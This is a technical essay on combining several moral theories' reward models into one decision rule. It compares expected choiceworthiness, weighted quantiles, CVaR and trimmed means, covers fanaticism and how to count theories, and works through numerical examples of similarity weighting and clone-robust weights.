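*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) proposes rules that use credences but resist domination by unlikely theories. In its example, a robot in a burning building has time to search only one of two rooms before the firefighters arrive. One person has collapsed in the right room. Four people live in the left room, and there is a 50 percent chance that they are still inside. A utilitarian theory with credence 0.99 favours the left room because searching it saves two people in expectation. A deontological theory with credence 0.01 favours the right room because someone there is clearly in danger.

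| Theory | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |

Under MEC, the robot goes right, because the expected values are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right. Szabo and colleagues object that a theory with 1 percent of the credence alone determines the choice. They consider two replacements for the mean. The weighted median is the score with at most half the credence above it and at most half below it. The k-trimmed mean drops the lowest- and highest-scoring theories, up to a total credence of k at each end, and takes the weighted sum of the rest. The robot goes left under the weighted median, and also under the trimmed mean with k = 0.1.

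They also define fanaticism. Added theories dominate if the rule ranks the actions as those theories alone would, and the original theories alone would rank them differently. For a given k below 0.5, a rule is k-fanatical if, for any original theories and actions, one can add theories that dominate and have a total credence of at most k. They call a rule Pascalian, after Pascal's wager, if it is k-fanatical for every such k, however small.

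Szabo and colleagues prove four results:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| MEC | Pascalian |
| Minimum | Pascalian |
| k-trimmed mean | fanatical only for credences above k |
| Weighted median | not fanatical for any credence below 0.5 |

For MEC, the added theory's scores contain a factor of 1 divided by its own credence, which cancels the credence out, and the gaps between its scores for different actions are large enough to outweigh everything else. For the minimum, the added theory doesn't need high stakes, because it can determine the result by scoring every action one or two points below the lowest existing score. For the median, the starting point is a single theory that scores one action 1 and another 0. This theory keeps more than half the credence whatever theory is added, so its scores remain the medians.

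### What changes below the median

The weighted median is the quantile at α = 0.5, except that Szabo and colleagues average the two middle scores when there is a tie. The same proof works for a lower α as long as the added theories have a total credence below α, because the original theory's scores then remain the quantiles. The proof fails when the total equals α, because a view with credence α that gives every action a lower score than any other view does determines every quantile, and therefore the whole ranking. So Q_α is k-fanatical exactly when k is at least α.

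Lowering α therefore makes the quantile more cautious and also reduces the credence at which a pessimistic view determines the choice. At α = 0.25, that threshold is a quarter. At α = 0.01, the deontological theory in the robot example meets the threshold, and the robot goes right. An optimistic view determines the choice only if it has more than 1 − α of the credence.

CVaR does worse by this definition because it is Pascalian at every level α. If a theory with a tiny credence assigns low enough scores, with wide enough gaps between them, those scores outweigh the rest of the worst α share. In the robot example, CVaR_0.25 is −400.96 for the left room and −41.92 for the right, so the robot goes right by a larger margin than under MEC. Someone who adopts credence weights to limit the influence of unlikely theories should choose the quantile or a trimmed mean over CVaR.

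How bad this is depends on what the credences stand for. Szabo and colleagues define credence as the extent to which a society supports a theory, and they object that society would not trust a robot that ignored 99 percent of it. If the 0.01 is instead the probability that going left is an atrocity, going right may be a sensible precaution. Szabo and colleagues concede that the median also has a serious drawback, since a theory with more than half the credence overrides all others no matter how much is at stake. They suggest that moderate trimming is probably the best compromise.

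### Trimming whole theories

A trimmed mean that removes only whole theories can change when a theory is split into exact copies, even if the copies' credences add up to the original credence. Suppose the trimming limit is k = 0.1. A harsh theory with credence 0.15 scores option A at −20 and option B at 4, while a mild theory with credence 0.85 scores them at 8 and 5. The rule can't remove the harsh theory because its credence exceeds the limit. If someone splits that theory into two copies with credence 0.075 each, the rule removes one of them, and the harsh view loses half its weight.

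| Version of the rule | A and B before the split | A and B after | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes whole theories | 3.8 and 4.85 | 5.3 and 4.55 | B, then A |
| Removes exactly 0.1 at each end | 6.25 and 4.94 | 6.25 and 4.94 | A both times |

Merging has the opposite effect. Two harsh theories with 0.075 each could protect themselves from trimming if their supporters presented them as one theory.

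To repair the rule, the designer should remove exactly k of the weight from each end, cutting through a theory where necessary, and divide by the weight that remains:

(1/(1 − 2k)) ∫ Q_u du, with u running from k to 1 − k.

This is a weighted average of quantiles, so splitting a theory into exact copies that share its weight cannot change it. The harsh theory keeps 0.05 of the remaining 0.8 whether or not it is split. Weighting by credence also preserves the result about fanaticism, since theories with a total credence of at most k still cannot dominate.

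Dividing by the remaining weight fixes another fault. The definition that Szabo and colleagues give leaves the credences of the surviving theories as they were, although the amount removed can differ between actions. An action that loses more weight then gets a smaller total, even if every theory prefers it. With k = 0.1, their rule makes B win in this example:

| Theory | Credence | Action A | Action B |
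|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Second | 0.8 | 11 | 9.8 |
| Third | 0.1 | 12 | 10 |

For A, the rule removes the first and third theories, which leaves 0.8 × 11 = 8.8. For B, it removes only the third, because the second theory gives the lowest score and has too much credence to remove. That leaves 0.8 × 9.8 + 0.1 × 9.9 = 8.83, so B scores slightly higher than A. With exact trimming, A scores 11 and B scores about 9.81.

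### Where the credences come from

All of this assumes that the designer's credences do not depend on how they listed the theories. MacAskill and colleagues argue briefly that people should be reasonably unsure about morality, but otherwise leave aside which credences one ought to have. They also don't take a position on whether the rule should use a person's actual credences or the ones their evidence supports.

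Spreading credence evenly over the list amounts to giving each model equal weight. The table shows what Q_0.25 selects under four even spreads, assuming that the Kantian and rights-based views score both actions as the deontological model does.

| Credence spread evenly over | Deontology's total | A and B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five views | 1/5 | 5 and 4.5 | A |
| Six views, with Kantian and rights-based deontology listed separately | 1/3 | 2 and 4.5 | B |
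| Utilitarianism, deontology and a group of all the others | 1/3 | 2 and 4 | B |
| Utilitarianism, a duty group with contractualism, and a character group with care | 1/6 | 5 and 4 | A |

Each group in the last two rows divides its third evenly among its members. Every designer in the table could say they had weighted by credence in views and treated the views impartially.

Equal credence is reasonable when the list of options doesn't depend on how a person describes them. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit should pay up to 10 cents, because there are ten possible digits and each appears equally often in the long run. Moral theories have no fixed list and no long-run frequencies. The list is infinite if it includes Baker's amplified versions, one for every positive number. No probability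 distribution is uniform over all positive numbers, so nobody can give all these theories equal credence.

Social support, as Szabo and colleagues use it, at least doesn't depend on which models the designer lists. If 20 percent of people are deontologists, adding a rights-based model to the system does not create more of them. But a survey also needs a list of answers. If it offers two kinds of deontology and one kind of utilitarianism, undecided people may spread their support across all three options, which would raise deontology's total. A designer could test for this by giving different lists to random halves of the sample and comparing the totals for each broad view. A large difference would mean that some of the measured credence came from the wording of the list.

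### New versions and unknown theories

Even someone with good credences has to revise them after learning of a theory they hadn't considered. Suppose the designer of the five models learns of a rights-based theory that scores A at 2 and B at 5, the same scores as the deontological model. One response is to divide deontology's 0.2 between the two, as Sophie did with her 60 percent credence in utilitarianism. The deontological total then stays at 0.2, and Q_0.25 still selects A.

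Szabo and colleagues use a different procedure in their definition of fanaticism, giving an added theory some credence and reducing the credence of every old theory in proportion. If the rights-based theory gets 0.1, each old view falls to 0.18 and the two deontological theories together have 0.28. A's Q_0.25 drops to 2, and B wins with 4.5. Repeating this procedure also brings back dilution. After three unrelated theories have each entered with credence 0.1, a view that began at 0.2 has about 0.146 and can no longer set Q_0.15 alone.

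In a third case, the designer had reserved 0.1 of their credence for theories nobody had thought of yet and given each of the five views 0.18. If the new theory takes that 0.1, no old view loses anything, but deontology again has 0.28 and B wins. The result before the discovery depends on how the designer scored the reserve. If they left it out and rescaled the rest, A had the higher Q_0.25. If they cautiously scored both actions 0 under it, B had the higher Q_0.25, by 4 to 2.

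The right response depends on what the original 0.2 covered. If it was credence in deontology as a whole, including versions not yet described, the new rights-based theory is one of those versions and should take its share from the 0.2. If it was credence only in Kant's ethics, the new theory's credence has to come from the reserve or from the other views. Designers can easily confuse the two, because they may train a model on the judgments of one version and then give it the weight of the whole view. They could avoid this by writing down what each weight covers before anyone proposes new models.

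### Delegates in proportion to credence

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose doing what an imaginary parliament would decide if each theory had delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. They note that it doesn't matter whether 90 delegates represent utilitarianism or nine represent each of ten varieties of it that agree about the choice. Delegates vote as individuals, so nobody has to decide which of them form a party.

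An action's lower quantile, Q_0.25, is at least x exactly when more than 75 of the 100 delegates score it at x or higher, so 25 lower scores are enough to keep it below x. PyTorch's quantile function doesn't accept weights, but a designer can get the same effect by entering each of the five views' scores 20 times. The function then returns 5 for A and 4.5 for B, as the definition requires. If the designer later adds a second model of one view, each of that view's two models gets ten entries.

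Unlike the quantile, Newberry and Ord's parliament lets delegates bargain. In their main example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 percent credence in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, 30 percent in one that also counts vertebrates, 10 percent in one that counts all animals, and 20 percent in a rule against eating pork. Only the 10 percent of delegates who count all animals strongly object to the clams. Newberry and Ord expect them to negotiate with the others and get the curry chosen, since nobody strongly objects to it. Under a quantile with α above 0.1, those delegates cannot bring the clams' score down to the score they give it, however strongly they object.

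Without bargaining, splitting a party can change the result of a vote. If 60 utilitarian delegates divide equally between two options, 40 opponents can win by all voting for a third. In the parliament, delegates negotiate as if a lottery weighted by votes would decide, which gives everyone a reason to compromise. The option with the most votes actually wins. Newberry and Ord admit that such a parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The quantile and CVaR avoid these cycles because each action's value doesn't depend on the alternatives.

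They also cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to empirical uncertainty is reckless about small probabilities, too timid, or open to cycles. The quantile shows a form of timidity because it does not respond to a view with credence below α, whatever the stakes. The parliament is a good way to use credences without counting theories, but it takes those credences as given. A designer who spread them evenly over a list of theories would give views the wrong number of delegates.

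### Weights that change with the situation

*Accounting for Context* starts with the measured support for each theory and adjusts it for how reliable the theory is for a particular action. In a new version of the robot example, the left room contains scarce insulin and the right room an unconscious patient. Credence is 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. The robot has too little time and computing power to predict how many lives the insulin would save, so utilitarianism gets a reliability of 0.1 for the left room. Multiplying credence by reliability and rescaling gives utilitarianism 0.13 and deontology 0.87 for that room. For the right room, where both theories are reliable, the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

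Multiplying credence by reliability passes the exact-split test, because two utilitarian theories with credence 0.3 each would still have a combined weight of 0.13. The paper's more cautious alternative, which takes the smaller of credence and reliability before rescaling, fails the test. In the left room, unsplit utilitarianism has credence 0.6 and reliability 0.1, so it gets 0.1, which rescales to a weight of 0.2. If it is split into two halves with credence 0.3 each, each half also gets 0.1, and their combined weight after rescaling is a third. A designer who adjusts for reliability should therefore multiply it by credence rather than take the smaller of the two.

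Multiplying does not prevent the violation of the weak Pareto principle. In the paper's example, one form of utilitarianism scores the left room at 1 and the right at 0, and another form scores them at 4 and 3. Both rank the left room higher. But the first form has a weight of 0.6 for the left room and 0.13 for the right, so the right room has the higher expected value, 2.61 to 2.2. The right room also wins under Q_0.25, by 3 to 1, and under CVaR_0.25, by about 1.4 to 1. Fixing utilitarianism's total credence would not help, because the weight moves between two versions of the same view.

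The paper compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses in the combined data, and concludes that the violation is not necessarily a fault. For reward models, the violation looks more like a reason to use one set of weights for all the actions in a comparison. A model that is unreliable on one action would then lose weight on all of them. Either way, someone has to supply the credences that the adjustment starts from.

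### Mergers that conserve weight

Even perfect credences do not protect CVaR from mergers, since the duty-based merger kept the total weight the same and still changed the choice. A defender of credence weights can answer that designers should never average models, and should use views only to set the weights. This rule protects models that already exist separately. But someone who trains a single model on both deontological and contractualist judgments has merged the two theories without ever producing separate scores. To call that a mistake, the defender needs a standard for when two theories differ enough to require separate models.

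## The case for a fixed standard of when two theories are one

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed such a standard to defend My Favourite Theory, the rule of following the theory one has most credence in. They count two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if a person is certain never to face a situation where the two prescribe different things. Gustafsson has since named this the Principle of Fine-Grained Individuation.

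They chose a fine standard because a coarser one would make the rule's advice arbitrary. Suppose someone counts two forms of utilitarianism as one theory, although they disagree about whether to bring more people into existence. When that choice comes up, "follow utilitarianism" does not settle it, and the person has to pick a version without help from the rule. If the two forms never disagree in practice, it doesn't matter which one the person follows.

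Under this principle, today's choice can depend on an unrelated future case. Sophie's 60 percent credence in utilitarianism counts as credence in a single theory only if she is certain that her two versions of it will never disagree about a choice she faces. If they might disagree once, twenty years from now, they count as two theories, and the rule reverses today's choice.

The standard also depends on what a system is for. An AI assistant that answers millions of people will encounter almost every kind of case, so its designer can rarely be certain that two reward models will always agree unless one is a copy of the other. For a system that only handles refund requests, several forms of utilitarianism might count as one theory.

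### A hundred Kantianisms and 98 prioritarianisms

Few people are certain about every detail of their moral view. MacAskill and colleagues object that, under the principle, any real person will have very little credence even in their favourite theory. In their example, Tracy can distribute resources unequally for a larger total benefit (option A) or equally for a slightly smaller one (option B). She has 2 percent credence in utilitarianism and 98 percent in prioritarianism, but she doesn't know exactly how much extra weight to give the worse off, so she has 1 percent credence in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. All 98 favour B, but they disagree in some very rare cases, so they count as separate theories. Utilitarianism is therefore her favourite theory, so the rule selects A.

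Gustafsson and Torpman had considered a similar case, with a hundred versions of Kantianism and one version of utilitarianism. If each version of Kantianism has a credence of 0.9 percent and utilitarianism has 10 percent, the rule selects utilitarianism even though the Kantian versions together have 90 percent of the credence.

They present critics with a dilemma, which Gustafsson restates for the prioritarian case. If critics think the many versions belong together as a unit, then there is a correct way to individuate theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. If critics are just adding up the credence behind each option, they are using My Favourite Option, the rule that can lead someone like Ursula to make cyclical choices.

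Gustafsson argues that even a weaker claim, that a theory with a tiny credence should not decide a case against almost all the others, leads to the same circles, only less often. For example, fifty equally credible theories might rank fifty options arranged in a ring, each putting a different option first and then going round the ring in the same direction. For any two neighbouring options, 49 of the 50 theories (98 percent) favour the earlier one, so a person who always follows the majority ends up back at the start.

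Gustafsson also considers the complaint that the rule is biased against theories with an arbitrary element, such as prioritarianism's exact weights, because nobody will have much credence in any one version. He replies that arbitrariness counts against a theory, so the bias may be justified. This reply is weak in Tracy's case, because she can take arbitrariness into account when she sets her credence in prioritarianism, and she still gives it 98 percent.

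The dilemma also doesn't cover critics who think that how prioritarianism is divided shouldn't change the answer. Suppose the utilitarian model scores A at 6 and B at 5, and every prioritarian model scores A at 4 and B at 6. If dividing prioritarianism conserves its total weight, Q_0.25 is 4 for A and 6 for B, whether prioritarianism has 98 models or one. Using the quantile therefore isn't circular, and nobody has to decide which division is correct. It does require a common scale, which My Favourite Theory doesn't need. Gustafsson has since given up that rule, though for reasons unrelated to individuation.

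### Grouping theories that are comparable

Gustafsson has also suggested a coarser version of the rule, drawing on Christian Tarsney's work. Under this version, one groups theories whose values can be compared, then maximizes expected choiceworthiness using only the class with the most credence. If Tracy's 98 prioritarianisms are comparable with one another but not with utilitarianism, their class has 98 percent of her credence, and she chooses B.

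MacAskill and colleagues reply that the problem returns if no theory is comparable with any other, because each class then has one member and utilitarianism wins again with 2 percent. This assumption has some plausibility, since even two versions of one moral view can lack an obvious common unit. Suppose one prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length and another at the cube root. If we compare them by what nine more years are worth to a 16-year-old, one cube-root unit equals about 2.5 square-root units, but for a 64-year-old it equals about 3.0.

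Grouping by comparability doesn't help a designer who uses a quantile or CVaR, because both rules require all the scores to be on one scale with a common zero. If the five reward models in the running example share such a scale, they all belong to one class, and the coarser rule just takes their mean. Otherwise, the designer cannot take a quantile across them.

### Same prescriptions, different scores

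My Favourite Theory uses only what theories prescribe, so a standard based on prescriptions suits it. The quantile and CVaR depend on scores, which can differ between two models that always prescribe the same actions. Suppose a strict deontological model scores A at 2 and B at 5, as in the running example, and a lenient one scores A at 4.5 and B at 5. If the two rank all actions in the same order, they count as one theory under the principle, but the designer still has to decide which model's scores represent that theory.

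| Who gets deontology's weight of 0.2 | A and B under Q_0.15 | Winner | A and B under CVaR_0.25 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strict model | 2 and 4 | B | 2.6 and 4.1 | B |
| The lenient model | 4.5 and 4 | A | 4.6 and 4.1 | A |
| Both, with 0.1 each | 4.5 and 4 | A | 3.6 and 4.1 | B |

Requiring the models to agree about gambles too would not be enough. If two models rank all gambles alike by average score, one model's scores equal the other's multiplied by a positive constant, plus a second constant. Both constants affect the quantile and CVaR without changing what either model prescribes.

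These rules therefore need a standard based on scores, such as counting two models as one only if they will always give every action the same score. If a merged model keeps the combined weight of the originals, this standard makes no difference, because merging models with identical scores leaves the lower quantile and CVaR unchanged. If every model gets equal weight, the standard removes exact copies, but a supplier could evade it by changing a single score by 0.001.

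A looser standard, such as counting models as one theory if their scores differ by less than 0.1, can contradict itself. If three models score an action at 5, 5.08 and 5.16, the middle one counts as the same theory as each of the others, but those two count as different theories.

A fine standard does most harm when every model gets equal weight. In Tracy's case the harm is small, because prioritarianism has 98 percent of the credence and would get 98/99 of the weight. But suppose a designer with five other models has only 5 percent credence in prioritarianism and adds all 98 versions. These versions would make up 98 of the 103 models and get 95 percent of the weight. At any level α from 0.05 to 0.95, the quantile would lie between the lowest and the highest prioritarian score. Prioritarianism would have far too much influence, whereas the same fine division leaves it with too little under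 My Favourite Theory.

### The grain sets the degree of caution

Conserved weight prevents this swamping, but the designer still has to choose how finely to divide the views, and that choice affects how cautious the rule is. Merging theories by weighted average can never lower CVaR. So among divisions whose coarser theories are averages of the finer ones, the finest has the lowest CVaR. The coarsest has a single theory, so its CVaR equals the mean at every level.

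The table shows this for the running example. The ten versions come from the earlier example, where each view has one version 3 points above its original scores and one 3 points below. The three groups are utilitarianism, deontology with contractualism, and virtue ethics with care. The two groups are utilitarianism and all the other views together.

| Division | A and B under CVaR_0.25 | Winner | A and B under Q_0.25 | Winner |
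|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten versions | 1.0 and 1.4 | B | 3 and 2 | A |
| Five views | 2.6 and 4.1 | B | 5 and 4.5 | A |
| Three groups | 4.5 and 4.15 | A | 4.5 and 4.75 | B |
| Two groups | 5.0 and 4.18 | A | 5 and 4.88 | A |
| One theory | 5.8 and 4.7 | A | 5.8 and 4.7 | A |

CVaR rises for both actions at every step down the table. The quantile does not always rise, and B has the higher quantile only with three groups.

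Changing how finely theories are divided is a clumsy way to adjust caution. Going from five views to three groups raises A's CVaR_0.25 to 4.5, the same value that the five separate models give at α = 0.64. For B, the same change is equivalent to raising α only to about 0.29. The grouping reduces the conflict between deontology and contractualism, which matters a great deal for A and hardly at all for B. A designer who wants less caution can raise α, which changes the rule in the same way for every view.

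The best argument for fixing a standard in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, is that a designer who could choose the grouping after seeing the scores could make either A or B win and describe the choice as a view about the structure of ethics. The five models can be grouped in 52 ways. With merging by average, B wins under CVaR_0.25 in 26 of them, A wins in 24, and two produce a tie.

The obvious standard is the finest division of theories, which would stop anyone from raising CVaR by merging them. But it is hard to say when a division is fine enough, and Thoma and Weisberg's objection to Buchak, that no option is free of risk at the finest level, also applies here.

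### Carr's proposal to do without theories

The philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr proposes dividing credence among hypotheses about how valuable the options really are, instead of among theories. Carr argues that this also avoids comparing values between theories, since there are no theories to compare.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that the difficulty can remain even without the theories. In one case, a man wonders whether he may eat fish. He finds a blog in which Peter Singer recommends maximizing one value function and an old manuscript in which W. D. Ross recommends another. He is uncertain only about functions, but he has no reason to think they use the same unit.

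Aboodi thinks the proposal can work when one person builds all the hypotheses from their own conflicting intuitions and keeps the unit fixed. For example, Inti is unsure about eating fish and gives neutral acts a value of 0. If animal suffering is negligible compared with human concerns, eating the fish is worth 1 and avoiding it −1. If that intuition is mistaken, eating it is worth −6, and avoiding it is still worth −1 because her frustration is equally bad. With equal credence in the two hypotheses, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding −1, so she avoids the fish.

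Inti's numbers share a zero as well as a unit, so a quantile could be taken over them. At any level up to 0.5, eating scores −6 and avoiding −1. But the −6, which is Inti's value for eating if her intuition is mistaken, may be an average. Suppose she thinks that fish might suffer less or more than she assumed, and replaces the −6 with −2 and −10, each with credence 0.25. The expected value of eating stays at −2.5, but its Q_0.25 and CVaR_0.25 fall to −10, while its Q_0.5 rises to −2. Carr's approach therefore avoids counting theories, but the person must still decide how finely to divide a hypothesis before giving it a number.

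Reward models trained separately on the judgments of utilitarians and deontologists resemble the blog and the manuscript in lacking a common unit. Aboodi notes that this is typical when the uncertainty comes from trusting experts or from disagreement among peers. A designer could get closer to Inti's situation by asking the same people to score actions under different moral assumptions, keeping the scores of a few reference actions fixed throughout.

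### Families of theories with one parameter

When versions of a moral view differ in only one parameter, such as the discount rate for future wellbeing, uncertainty about the theory amounts to uncertainty about that parameter, as Dietrich points out. Credences in the parameter's values then give a probability distribution over an option's value.

Suppose a project will produce 100 units of wellbeing in 50 years, and the right discount rate lies between 0 and 2 percent a year. At a rate of r, the project is worth 100 × e^(−50r) today, which is 100 at a rate of 0 and 36.8 at 2 percent. If a designer represents the family by those two extremes with equal weight, Q_0.25 is 36.8. With either five or 101 evenly spaced rates, it is 47.2. As long as the family's total weight stays the same, adding more versions soon has little effect on the quantile.

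How the designer spreads credence over the parameter still matters. Someone else might describe the same family by the share of value that remains after 50 years, which runs from 0.368 to 1. Spreading credence evenly over that share gives a Q_0.25 of 52.6. Judging by Q_0.25, a designer who spreads credence evenly over rates would choose a project worth 50 today over the delayed project, while one who spreads it evenly over shares would choose the delayed project. The mean also rises, from 63.2 to 68.4, but here it is above 50 in both cases, so a designer who maximises expected value would choose the delayed project either way.

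Dietrich and Jabarian (2022), in *Decision under normative uncertainty*, compare uncertainty about values to the original position, a thought experiment in which people choose without knowing who they will turn out to be. In the original position, one can assign an equal chance of being each person because the society has a definite number of people. Discount rates can't be given equal chances in the same way, because there is no definite number of them.

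Theories that differ in only one parameter don't always share a scale. Versions of a theory with different discount rates are easy to put on a common scale, because they all agree about the value of a benefit today. Square-root and cube-root prioritarianism also differ in only one parameter, but they have no obvious common unit. Dietrich assumes full comparability and calls such assumptions strong and debatable.

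Where the scale is secure, a parametric family can give the quantile a distribution that doesn't depend on how anyone lists or labels the versions. This requires credences that are someone's actual beliefs, not an even spread. A designer could ask people how likely the right rate is to be at least 1.5 percent. If they say 25 percent, Q_0.25 is 47.2 however one describes the family, because the rate is at least 1.5 percent exactly when the remaining share is at most 0.472.

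## The case for making similar reward models share weight

A survey can measure people's credence in different values of a single parameter, such as the discount rate, but no single parameter connects deontology to the ethics of care. A third proposal avoids having to decide what counts as a separate theory. The designer measures how similar the reward models' scores are and splits weight among near-duplicates. If a second team supplies a deontological model that agrees with the first team's almost everywhere, the two together get roughly the weight of one model.

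Some developers already do this. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which describes a training system for medical language models, computes the correlation C between each pair of reward models on the current batch of responses, and reduces the weight of model k by the factor

1 / (1 + Σ |C_kj|), summed over the other models j.

This keeps a group of similar models, such as several format checkers, from dominating the reward. Two identical models that are uncorrelated with all the others get a factor of 1/2 each, so together they count as one. The formula corrects much less for duplicates when all the models are correlated with one another, as moral views that agree about ordinary cases probably would be. If five models all have correlations of 0.5 with one another and the designer copies one of them, the two copies together get 0.30 of the total weight, which is closer to the third they would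 get under equal weighting than to the original fifth. The absolute value is also odd for moral views, because two models that always disagree lose as much weight as two that always agree.

### Cloned candidates and cloned voters

The idea comes from voting theory. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) describes running for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. He nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Without Charlotte in the race, her supporters would presumably have elected Michelle.

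Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between two of them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the group wins, or whether any particular outsider wins. Plurality voting fails this test because clones split their votes. The Borda Rule fails in the opposite direction, since a candidate gains on the others when a slightly less popular clone joins the ballot.

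Real candidates are rarely exact clones. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) measures how close two candidates are to being clones, either by the share of voters that would have to be removed or by the number of swaps needed in voters' rankings. Instant-runoff voting, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule are independent of exact clones, but with four or more candidates, none of them is independent of approximate clones in general, however close the two are. In data from Scottish local elections, mini-jury deliberations and figure skating, however, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely removing one of them was to change the winner.

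Reward models that score actions correspond to voters, and voting theory treats duplicate voters differently from duplicate candidates. Ten people who share an opinion are supposed to have ten votes. Tideman defines a property called homogeneity, under which duplicating the whole electorate doesn't change the result, but it doesn't cover duplicating a single voter.

Computer scientists have studied rules for online votes in which one person can vote under several names. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) looks for rules that treat all options alike and under which nobody ever gains by casting extra votes or staying away. The only such rules are largely random. With some fixed probability, they pick any option at random. Otherwise, they draw two options at random and choose the one every voter prefers, or toss a coin if the voters disagree. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness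 and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) finds that no rule without randomness meets all these requirements when voters may hold any strict ranking. In the running example, Conitzer's rules would always choose between A and B by chance, because the utilitarian model prefers A and the deontological model prefers B.

Similarity weighting avoids this result because it is designed for a weaker goal. It reduces the gain from adding votes that resemble existing ones, but not the gain from adding votes that differ.

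### Weights from overlapping neighbourhoods

The most careful version comes from Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*. Their main application is benchmarks that combine many tests of an AI model. Each test acts as a voter, and there is no presumption that every test deserves an equal vote. They assume that the designer has placed the tests in a space where distance measures dissimilarity, and look for a function that assigns weights adding up to 1 to any finite set of points. They ask for five things:

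- Every point gets some weight.
- Points that one could swap without changing any distances get equal weight (symmetry).
- Points that are close enough together get nearly equal weight.
- Moving every point slightly changes the weights only slightly (continuity).
- Adding a near-copy of a point barely affects points beyond a set distance from the copy.

The last condition is Berriaud and Wattenhofer's version of clone-proofness. A stronger and more natural version would require a cluster of near-copies to keep, at every scale, the weight its members would have as a single point, but they show that this conflicts with the other conditions. Under the stronger version, if there is one isolated point and a tight cluster of three, the cluster gets half the weight. If two of the three are far closer to each other than to the third, those two count as one point, so they get 1/8 each and the third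 gets 1/4. If the three form an equilateral triangle, symmetry gives them 1/6 each. The cluster can be as small as one likes in both cases, so three almost identical points would get very different weights depending on their arrangement. Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep equal treatment of near-copies and give up the stronger condition, so adding a copy of one point can take weight from its close neighbours.

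Their construction has three steps. First, draw a ball of radius r around each point. Second, treat every location z inside at least one ball as a voter with one vote, which it divides equally among the points whose balls contain it. Third, average these votes over the whole region U that the balls cover. The weight of point x is

w(x) = (1/volume of U) × ∫ 1/n(z) dz,

where the integral runs over the ball around x and n(z) is the number of balls that contain z. Two points in the same place share every vote, while two points at least 2r apart share none. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that these weights meet all five conditions when distance is ordinary straight-line distance. If one instead adds up the differences along each axis, symmetry fails.

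This removes the contradiction caused by a fixed similarity threshold. For the earlier scores of 5, 5.08 and 5.16, a radius of 0.05 gives the middle model a weight of 0.31 and the outer two 0.35 each, and nobody has to sort the models into groups.

### Two nearly identical deontological models

Suppose a designer adds a second deontological model that scores A at 2.2 instead of 2, and B at 5 like the first. Each model is a point in a plane whose coordinates are its scores for A and B, and each point has a circle of radius r = 0.5 around it. The closest points among the original five models are 1.12 apart, so none of their circles overlap and each of the five would have a weight of 0.2.

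The two deontological circles share 75 percent of their area, so together they cover 1.25 times the area of one circle. Deontology's total weight is therefore 1.25/5.25, or 0.238, and each of the other four views has a weight of 0.190. Counting up from A's lowest score, the cumulative weight is still below 0.25 after both deontological scores, so A's Q_0.25 is the next score, the care model's 5. A wins because B's Q_0.25 is only 4.5.

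| Weights | Deontology's total | A and B under Q_0.25 | Winner | A and B under CVaR_0.25 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per model | 0.333 | 2.2 and 4.5 | B | 2.07 and 4.17 | B |
| Conserved | 0.200 | 5 and 4.5 | A | 2.68 and 4.10 | B |
| Similarity, r = 0.1 | 0.333 | 2.2 and 4.5 | B | 2.07 and 4.17 | B |
| Similarity, r = 0.5 | 0.239 | 5 and 4.5 | A | 2.23 and 4.12 | B |
| Similarity, r = 1 | 0.252 | 2.2 and 4.5 | B | 2.10 and 4.05 | B |

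The choice under the quantile depends on the radius, but not in a simple way. At 0.1, the two deontological circles don't overlap, so the second deontological model counts in full. At 1, they overlap almost completely, but the virtue model's circle also overlaps those of the contractualist and care models, so these three models lose weight and deontology's share rises to just over a quarter.

Similarity weighting protects well against mass copying. With r = 0.5, if every deontological model lies within 0.05 of the original, together they get at most 0.23 of the weight, even if there are thousands of them. If every model had equal weight, that many copies would determine the quantile by themselves. A supplier who wants more influence has to submit models that differ from each other. In this example they don't have to differ by much, because a second model that scores A at 2.3 already brings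 deontology's total to a quarter of the weight. The weights change smoothly with the scores, but the quantile still jumps when a total crosses α.

Exact weights are also hard to compute for large collections, because overlapping balls can divide the space into exponentially many pieces. Berriaud and Wattenhofer instead estimate the weights by sampling random points. For six models, their method needs about 930,000 points per model to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that every estimate is within 0.01 of the true weight. Precision matters in the example because deontology's total weight is only 0.011 below the level at which the choice changes.

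### Duplicate answers in preference data

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) applies a similar idea to the data used to train a reward model. Standard training uses regularized maximum likelihood, which finds the rewards that make the annotators' comparisons most probable, with a penalty on large rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that this method ranks answers by Borda count, so near-duplicate answers can change the ranking.

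In the proof by Procaccia and colleagues, 40 percent of annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z, 30 percent rank them Z, X, Y, and 30 percent rank them Y, Z, X. Annotators usually choose the answer they prefer but sometimes err. The table shows each answer's Borda count, which here is the sum of its chances of beating each answer in the set, counting 0.5 for itself.

| Answer | Original set | With a copy of Z |
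|---|---|---|
| X | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Y | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Z | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Y beats Z 64 percent of the time and X only 45 percent, so adding a second Z helps Y more than X. The trained reward model then ranks Y first, although no annotator has changed their opinion.

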